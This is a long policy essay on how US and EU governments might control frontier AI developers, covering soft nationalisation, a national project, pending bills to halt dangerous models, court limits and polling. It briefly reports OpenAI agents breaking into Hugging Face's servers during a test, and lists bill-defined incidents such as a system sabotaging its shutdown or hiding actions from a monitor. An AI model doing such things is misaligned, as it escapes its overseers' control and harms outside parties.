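This scenario assumes that researchers have somewhere better to go. If the government took over every American developer at once, those who left would have to move abroad or change fields, so fewer would go. Losing researchers would defeat the purpose of nationalisation if the government wanted to stay ahead of China, but a government that mainly wanted to slow AI down might not mind.

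### Control that grows without a takeover

Soft nationalisation is a gradual increase in government control over companies that stay in private hands. Thierer uses the word "soft" more broadly, to include public stakes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages:

1. Visibility. The company reports its models' abilities, its computing clusters and its incidents.
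2. Conditional permission. The company needs officials' agreement for some training runs, releases or customers.
3. Operational integration. The company does classified work, depends on defence contracts and gives the government priority in a crisis.

An outright takeover would become likely only if these stages failed or a crisis struck. The United States was at the first stage under Biden and reached the second in 2026, with the controls on releases. The essay names four events that could push it further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos was an early example of the first. China's government has more power over its companies, but according to the essay it will probably steer them in a similar way, because seizing them could drive away the engineers it needs.

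Arrangements short of nationalisation are attractive to a government, which gets much of what it wants without paying shareholders or defending a seizure in court. When people asked Altman about nationalisation after Hegseth's threats against Anthropic, he said it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that a close partnership with governments was very important.

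The phrase can exaggerate, though. Government inspectors work permanently at American nuclear power plants, which nobody calls nationalised. A better test is whether officials can order a company to build what they want, as well as forbid things. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to give this kind of order, because he wanted Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that its legality would depend on what the government demanded. Ordering a company to train a different model is much harder to justify than ordering it to sell an existing one.

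Soft nationalisation also gives the public fewer chances to object. An outright takeover would probably need an act of Congress, and a court would settle the price. When control grows through contracts, requests and emergency letters, legislators may never vote on the result.

### One project instead of several companies

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim so many advanced chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this.

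Supporters of a single national project expect three benefits. The government could guard the model's weights better than a company can, and the research organisation RAND has found that companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign state without government help. American developers would no longer race one another. The government could also stop all frontier training in the country with one order, whereas OpenAI's pauses in 2026 applied only to OpenAI.

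Having fewer developers can reduce the total risk of losing control of a disastrous AI system. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were below that. These figures are invented, and a project whose leaders believed they were racing China might take bigger risks than any of the companies.

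Having fewer developers makes other dangers worse. If someone uses AI to seize power, rival models help the defenders, but a single project would leave none outside government control. A spy inside the project could also steal everything at once, and a mistake in its safety methods would affect every system it built. The project might also alarm other countries. The Cairo Review essay warns that China could come to see American developers as parts of a national security programme, and an official project would confirm that view.

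Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to create a single national AI project, but proposes ways to make one less dangerous. Congress would set up a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse a new training run. Researchers would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model passed a listed threshold. Junior staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A dissenter could stay anonymous and have a representative argue the case. The project would also plan for the theft of its model and for an attempt by insiders to seize power. For urgent warnings, she points to an American intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time to alert the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

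These are sensible rules, but much depends on whether the president obeys the board, and in a secret project few outsiders would know if he didn't.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects over time and eventually seek agreements with rival countries. Members would join because they needed the advanced chips. Belfield expects the partnership to be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.

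His plan assumes that better models will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power. If a method that needed much less worked nearly as well, outsiders could build frontier models without joining the project. Including allies would make the project answerable to more than one government, but it would also slow decisions and give more people access to its secrets.

### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

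A national AI project could be organised like the project that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, which was under army command but was largely built and run by private contractors such as DuPont. AI and nuclear technology also both need large, expensive sites, and Belfield notes that advanced chips and the equipment to make them have even fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does.

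The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in other ways. The bomb had one customer and one purpose, while AI companies sell their models to the public. A test in the desert showed that the bomb worked, but no single test could show that a model will stay under control. The Manhattan Project also started before there was a nuclear industry to protect. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which the largest American technology companies together now spend on buildings and equipment in about a month.

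The Manhattan Project's history is more useful as a warning. Because of the project's secrecy, Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb when he became president in April 1945, although he had been vice-president for nearly three months. The Soviet Union still got the bomb's design from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team. The scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for reasons of conscience. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AI project to be able to abandon its goal if the evidence turns against it, and the Manhattan Project shows how hard that is once the work is well under way.

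### If the government changes hands or breaks the law

| | A new government takes office | The government breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Public stake | It inherits the shares and can sell them. A stake with votes also gives it influence over the companies. | Private shareholders and other directors can object and go to court. |
| Nationalisation | It inherits the companies and can replace their managers. | The managers answer to the people breaking the law. Staff can still refuse, resign or warn the public. |
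| Single project | It inherits the country's only frontier developer, perhaps without knowing much about it. | The same applies, but no other developer has a comparable model, and secrecy may keep courts and legislators from finding out. |

Sanders tries to protect his fund from politics by limiting each party to four commissioners. That may not be enough, because since 2025 Trump has dismissed members of several independent commissions before their terms ended. A later president could dismiss the fund's commissioners too, and use the fund's votes to reward friendly companies. A stake without votes would give a president much less power to misuse.

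Under Belfield's partnership, unlike the purely American versions, foreign governments could put pressure on a president who misused the project. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. These governments could also lose their place in the project, as Britain did in nuclear research. Britain shared its research with the United States during the war under an agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt, but in 1946, with both men out of office, Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing.

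A public stake is the easiest of the three to undo, because the government can sell its shares. It can also sell nationalised companies, though this may take a long time. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, supposedly as a temporary measure, and still controlled them 17 years later. A single project would be the hardest to undo, since someone would have to rebuild competing companies that had lost their researchers and computing power.

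## Laws that would let a government stop a model, and limits on that power

Several members of Congress want to replace improvised measures, such as the export-control order of June 2026, with a statute that gives an official clear power to stop a dangerous model and limits the use of that power. Congress had passed none of their bills by early December, and any not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

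A law that lets a government stop a model has to specify which companies it covers, who tests their models, what finding allows the government to act, who decides and how quickly, how the company can appeal, and whether state laws remain in force. These parts depend on one another. For example, a right to go to court does little to help a company if the order expires before a judge is allowed to hear the case.

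### The proposals in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have led the work in the House. They first published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft relied on audits, fines and court orders, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no emergency power to stop a model. Capitol Releases reports that after seven weeks of comments, they reworked the parts on frontier models into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The new bill does include an emergency power. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

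The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, dates from the same day in July. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want the largest developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems and the secretary of homeland security to be able to order a shutdown.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill with a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan reports that the senators disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that they were close to an agreement when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

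Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill and shown it privately to lawmakers. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Frontier developers | Anyone training a model with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Companies earning at least $500 million from systems that cost over $100 million to train |
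| Who tests | Private evaluators with a federal licence | In dispute | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Private evaluators with a federal licence, for the largest companies | Nobody before release |
| What allows action | A breach of the act's duties | A judgement that the model is unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | An imminent risk of harm on much the same scale | An incident that has already happened |
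| Who decides | A court, at an attorney general's request | The government, with details unsettled | A federal judge | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary |
| How long a stop lasts | No emergency stop | Unsettled | Not reported | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit |
| Appeal | Ordinary court procedure | Federal court | The government must persuade a judge first | A hearing, then a federal court in Washington | A request to reconsider, or the D.C. Circuit appeals court |
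| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some laws on disclosure and incident reporting | Overrides laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Leaves them alone |
| Status | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Talks reported on hold | Under revision | In House committee | Introduced on 23 July |

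### What would allow the government to act

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same numbers, which come from California's SB 53. Both also require the danger to be imminent, and that word may matter more than the numbers. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can help design a dangerous virus. Nobody is known to be planning an attack, and one might take a year to prepare. If "imminent" means that an attack is close, the government must allow the release. If it means that releasing the model would make an attack possible, the government can stop almost any model with that ability. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act explains the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which fits both readings.

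Safety campaigners attacked Anthropic's draft as soon as it leaked. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. He is probably right about the comparison with current practice, since an official can now use an export-control letter without showing imminent danger or persuading a judge. But some of that difficulty is deliberate, and Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved because it has just fought the Pentagon in court.

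The draft is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier requests. In June Amodei wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". He compared them to aircraft, which a regulator can refuse to certify without proving that a crash is imminent. The draft's grounds for blocking a model also omit automated AI research, one of the four dangers in his June proposal, though Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented what it had proposed then. By late November Amodei was again asking for broader powers, including one to block internal training.

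The AI Kill Switch Act lets the secretary act only after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, also counts, even if nobody is hurt. An office assistant that deleted the wrong files might qualify on a strict reading, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

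The same bill would not cover a model that could obviously help with a massacre but had not yet misbehaved. It also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents carried out that attack during a test. The government could argue that this no longer counted as structured testing once the agents broke into another company's servers, but rewriting the bill's definition would be safer.

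For routine assessments, the FRONTIER Act uses a cost-benefit test. A developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh what remains:

B > p × L

where B is the benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss. With invented numbers, a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass if its expected benefits were above $10 billion. Drug regulators make a similar comparison, but the patient who takes the drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects. The people killed by an AI-assisted epidemic might never have used the model.

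### Who would test the models

Several of these bills rely on regulatory markets, an idea that Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed for AI in 2019. The government decides what result it wants and licenses private evaluators to check for it. Each company chooses and pays its own evaluator. Evaluators compete to develop better tests, and the government revokes the licences of those that do a bad job.

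A private evaluator can pay technical staff more than a government agency can, and can change its methods without waiting for a new regulation. But evaluators may compete for clients by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator, who would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes first. The government could order extra assessments, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the evaluators were independent. An evaluator who found an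 imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Anthropic's draft sets the same deadline for reporting to the Commerce Department but would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Two provisions weaken the FRONTIER Act's evaluators. Evaluators would be almost immune from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be thorough. A company would have to answer their recommendations in writing, but the section on evaluators sets no penalty for rejecting them. Under that section, the government could force a change only if it showed that a catastrophe was imminent.

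Amodei would accept either licensed evaluators or a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, and it left Boeing to review important parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but it depended on Boeing to tell it what to look for. An AI regulator would have the same problem and much less time, since certifying a new airliner takes years and frontier developers release new models every few months.

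The standards body that Demis Hassabis prefers would resemble FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Any firm that sells securities to the public normally has to join FINRA and help pay for it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while a government agency approves the rules and hears appeals. This arrangement could give an AI regulator money and expertise quickly. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and no single one can easily control it. A body for frontier AI would depend on a handful of companies for most of its money and experts, so the risk of regulatory capture would be much higher.

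Sam Altman's international forum addresses the separate problem that no national regulator can inspect a rival country's developers. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect nuclear sites and report violations but cannot close a site. Closing one is up to governments and the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action. A forum of this kind could help countries trust an agreement to slow down, but it would do little to stop the US government from mistreating an American company.

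All of these designs also need tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's proposal on this point, saying that it lists obligations that actually have to be met in order and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. A law can require an evaluator to measure whether a model might escape control, but the evaluator can't do it well until researchers know how.

### Who decides, and when a judge can step in

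The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary a procedure to follow:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order that suspends or restricts a model. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order lasts for up to 45 days.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, must show the company the information behind the order, and has to prove that the evidence is adequate.
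3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

This is a large improvement on what happened in June. Every order would have to state the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix the government would accept. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with sensitive details removed.

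The safeguards are weakest in the first 45 days. The official who issued the order also decides the outcome of the hearing, or picks the person who runs it, and courts can't review a provisional order until a final one follows. A secretary could therefore delay a launch by six weeks, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence in court. A second order would require materially different facts, but even one six-week delay matters in an industry where the lead changes that often.

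The bill lets companies bring constitutional claims during this period, but only claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's position under the act, is unconstitutional. When Anthropic won against the Pentagon in California, it argued that officials had used their power to punish it for speaking out, and a claim like that might have to wait. Courts dislike reading a law in a way that shuts out constitutional complaints, so a judge might hear such a claim anyway, but Congress could easily add these claims to the exception.

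Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). This need not be slow, since federal judges in ordinary civil cases can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it usually lasts up to 14 days. The harder problem is that few judges could assess a classified claim about a model's hacking ability, and many would trust the government when rushed. A sensible compromise would let the secretary halt a model alone for a few days, then require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

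Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and the request would be denied automatically if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. The order would stay in force in the meantime and would not expire on its own. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

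Neither bill relies mainly on fines. Breaking a FRONTIER Act order would bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, about a twentieth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Wilful violations would also carry prison terms of up to ten years, which would probably worry executives more.

The FRONTIER Act's most important limit on the executive is its exclusivity clause. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except by following the act. A company could sue immediately if an official issued an order for that reason outside the act. Without a clause like this, a new statute would only add to the powers the administration already uses.

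### The June withdrawal under two of the bills

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, he would first have had to make a preliminary judgement that the models presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The decision would still have been his, and he could still have acted that evening. He could also have aimed the order at foreign users, because the act allows restrictions on categories of people.

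Anthropic would have had a good answer. According to Trahan's summary, the risk counts only if the model gives help with a cyberweapon that is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same flaws. If officials had evidence of something worse, they would have had to show it to Anthropic at the hearing.

| | What happened | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under the AI Kill Switch Act |
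|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law | An imminent catastrophic risk | Probably none, so officials fall back on export law |
| What Anthropic learns on 12 June | The ban, without details of the concern | The danger, any possible repair and the conditions for lifting the order | The ban, without details |
| What Congress learns | No notice required by the act | A copy of the order by 15 June | No report, because there is no order under the act |
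| Hearing | None required | On request by 22 June, with a decision by 22 July at the latest | None |
| End of the restriction | 30 June, when Lutnick withdraws it | 27 July at the latest, unless he issues a final order | Whenever Lutnick chooses |

The actual restriction lasted 18 days, so under the FRONTIER Act Anthropic would probably have had its models back before the hearing ended, and no court would have examined the evidence. The main benefit would have been that Anthropic knew exactly what to fix, so it might have fixed it sooner or shown that there was little to fix.

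Lutnick could also have tried to avoid the act, because its exclusivity clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for acting. His letter gave a different reason, that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. An official who describes the danger as less urgent might therefore still be able to use export law. Congress could close this gap by making the act the only way to suspend general access to a model on any safety or security ground.

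The AI Kill Switch Act would have changed very little in the Fable case, although Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Nobody had shown that Fable had caused mass harm or escaped control, and the bill doesn't count a weakness that researchers find in structured testing as a covered incident. The government could also still have used the export-control letter under the bill.

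### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU already has such a law, the AI Act. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and run its own tests. If it has a serious and well-supported concern, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

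The danger doesn't have to be imminent, and it can include harm to fundamental rights as well as mass casualties. This makes the European power broader than any of the American proposals that specify a trigger. But the European law's duties mostly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they cover less internal use than the FRONTIER Act would.

The Commission could not enforce the duties for new models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum would be about $2 billion. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge enforcement. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, it opened a case against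 X in December 2023 and took two years to issue its first fine. Until AI cases reach that stage, much depends on a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

### What the US Constitution allows

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. If releasing a model counts as speech, a government power to block releases would be very hard to defend in court.

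Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that a licensing system for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, because programmers use code to express ideas to each other. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the judges could settle the question. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Companies would have the weakest claim over training and internal use, where they aren't communicating with the public.

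Whether such a law survives in court also depends on the government's reason for it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because Congress was worried about data collection. A law meant to stop models from helping with weapons would probably fare better than one aimed at their political opinions. The FRONTIER Act's short list of dangers therefore makes it easier to defend in court as well as harder to abuse.

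If courts did treat releases as speech, who has to go to court, and how soon, would become crucial. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system because it left cinema owners to go to court. The Court held that the censor must promptly go to a judge and prove its case. Anthropic's draft fits that rule well, but the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review fits it badly.

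Since 2022 the Supreme Court has expressly required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Both rulings make it riskier to control AI with old laws and give the government a reason to want a new one. Also in 2024, the Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud in its own hearings, because defendants had a right to a jury. The Kill Switch Act might run into this problem, since it lets the homeland security secretary impose fines of up to $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act avoids it by requiring the attorney general to sue for the money.

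The exclusivity clause could not fully bind a president, who could claim that an emergency justified ignoring it. But when the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The clause would put a president who bypassed the act in that position.

### Models that nobody can recall

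A stop order does little once a developer has published a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its answers, but the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. It would generally not cover someone who downloaded the weights independently, and a Chinese developer could ignore it.

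For open-weight models, the government can act usefully only before publication, which is also when a free speech objection is strongest. The government might have to prove an imminent danger before anyone has used the model. A law could allow a short delay for testing before an irreversible release, with a lower standard of proof than for a long ban. None of the published bills makes that distinction.

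The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. They can't shut down copies they no longer control, so applying this duty strictly to models with published weights would amount to banning them. The bill partly avoids this by covering companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar. It also requires officials to consider how a company makes its weights available when they update the definitions, so the homeland security secretary would decide much of the future of open models.

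### Whether state laws survive

Preemption may decide whether any of this passes. For three years, the Great American AI Act would have overridden every state law aimed specifically at AI development. Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought preemption on that scale would make it do more harm than good. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted by Roll Call, complained that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

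The FRONTIER Act overrides much less state law, but permanently. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws, but could not set their own requirements for developers to publish safety plans, undergo audits or report incidents. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the strong audits but asked for further changes, according to Capitol Releases.

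The bill gives officials 180 days to write the main federal rules, and the largest companies would not need an evaluator until at least a year after the government licensed the first one. The section on state laws has no matching delay, so California could lose the power to enforce its own requirements before the federal ones were fully working.

*Congress moves at tech pace* raises two more objections. First, if a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption standing, developers might answer to neither level of government. A clause reviving state laws in that case would easily remove the risk. Second, the bill drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, although it invites the public to report incidents. California's protections would probably survive, because they concern how a company treats its employees, not what it discloses, but they wouldn't help employees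 in states without similar protections.

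## How politicians and the public weigh the risks

Whether Congress passes any of these bills will depend partly on what legislators and voters fear most. Few of them know how a frontier model works, so they tend to compare it to technologies they know better, and the comparison they choose often determines which policy they support.

### Four comparisons

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview makes a good test case.

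| If AI is like | The general policy | What should have happened to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft or drugs | Approval before sale | A public agency tests it and decides whether Anthropic may sell it |
| Nuclear weapons | A state monopoly, and treaties | The government takes charge of it and seeks limits with other countries |
| The early internet | Few rules until harm appears | Anthropic releases it if it wants to, and courts and customers deal with the consequences |
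| A public utility | Public ownership, or regulated prices and a duty to serve everyone | Every customer can buy it on the same terms |

Dario Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft, while Kevin Hassett's standard of proven safety is roughly the one the United States applies to drugs. Both comparisons sensibly put the burden of proof on the maker, but proving a model safe is harder than they suggest. A drug company can test its product against a specific disease and count who recovers, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Its worst effects may also come from people trying to cause them, which drug trials don't have to account for.

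Spencer Ackerman calls AI a possible weapon of mass destruction to argue for nationalisation, and Sam Altman's proposed international forum borrows from the nuclear inspectorate. The nuclear comparison suits the scale of the worst outcomes. But inspectors can count the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, while a thief can copy a model's weights as easily as any other file. Governments could also monopolise warheads without depriving the public of anything useful, whereas AI has civilian uses such as writing software. The comparison is little help in understanding loss of control, because warheads don't pursue goals of their own.

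People who want few rules for AI like to compare it to the early internet. The Internet Governance Project writes that "AI governance is, after all, just like Internet governance", and Adam Thierer has long made similar arguments. In 1997 the Clinton administration decided to leave online commerce mostly to private companies, and American firms came to dominate it. People who want more rules cite the internet's later history. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton warns Democrats not to repeat the debate over social media after 2016, when Congress never passed meaningful rules and left judges and juries to regulate the platforms. The comparison is most misleading about how quickly harm can occur. The internet's harms mostly built up over years, but a model that can break into hospital computer systems could do its damage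 in a day.

The left-wing People's Policy Project groups AI with the power grid and the railways. Its *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports a poll in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. Comparing AI to a utility draws attention to who gets access and at what price, which the other comparisons neglect. But a utility's duty to serve everyone would have forbidden Anthropic to withhold Mythos. Utilities also tend to be local monopolies selling something that hardly changes, while AI developers compete and replace their models every few months.

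### Four fears

The main camps of late 2026 differ in what they fear most, and each has members from both sides of American politics.

| Greatest fear | A prominent holder | In their words | An unlikely ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies | Senator Bernie Sanders | AI should benefit humanity, "not just the richest people on the planet" | Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida |
| The federal government | Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir | "we're going to be nationalized" | Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress |
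| China | President Trump | "America is going to win it", on the AI race | Dario Amodei, whose company is fighting the administration in court |
| AI itself | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares | Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, former advisers to Trump and Obama, who both signed the 2025 appeal against superintelligence |

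These alliances are narrow. DeSantis supports a bill to protect consumers from electricity prices that data centres push up (Fortune, 2026), a far more modest measure than Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' shares. Karp told his fellow executives that public momentum favoured nationalisation (Fortune, 2026), so he is worried about angry voters as well as officials, and his company, Palantir, sells software to the government. Conner objects to what the present administration has already done. A coalition like this can block a measure more easily than it can pass one. Republican governors and liberal campaigners, for example, helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but would have struggled to write a law together.

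People's distrust of the federal government also depends on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way. Many voters evidently judge the government by who is president, so these figures will probably shift again if the other party wins the White House.

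### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want more regulation of AI and think it is moving too fast, and the events of 2026 barely changed their minds. In February, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported almost the same figure in late September, after the public had heard about Mythos, the export controls and the attack on Hugging Face. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same question about regulation in late winter and again in summer, and the share who thought the government had done too little rose only from 65% to 68%.

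People had to choose between the state and the companies in two surveys from June: Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) and Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. An earlier Fox News poll, described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), asked about parts of the state separately. The table shortens the questions slightly.

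| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | How confident are you in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 67% not too confident or not at all |
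| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | How confident are you in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% not too confident or not at all |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety? | 49% the US government, 15% AI companies |
| Fox News, June 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Which is the greater threat to the country's future? | 52% Big Tech, 47% big government |
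| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | 28% the tech industry, 26% states, 24% Congress, 11% the president |

Americans distrust the government slightly more than the companies, but by more than three to one they want it to have the final say. These answers are compatible, because someone can doubt that an official will do the job well and still prefer the official to a company that profits from the result. In 2019, Fox's respondents feared big government more than Big Tech, by 58% to 35%.

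In Verasight's survey 81% supported letting the government block a model found to pose a risk, but "the government" is a vague phrase, and in the Fox poll only 11% wanted the president to oversee AI. Since June 2026 the executive branch has been deciding on releases without a law, and the 81% does not show that the public approves of that system. Voters also seem to prefer that the state regulate AI rather than use it. Harbath found in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that more voters disapproved than approved of each government use of AI in her survey.

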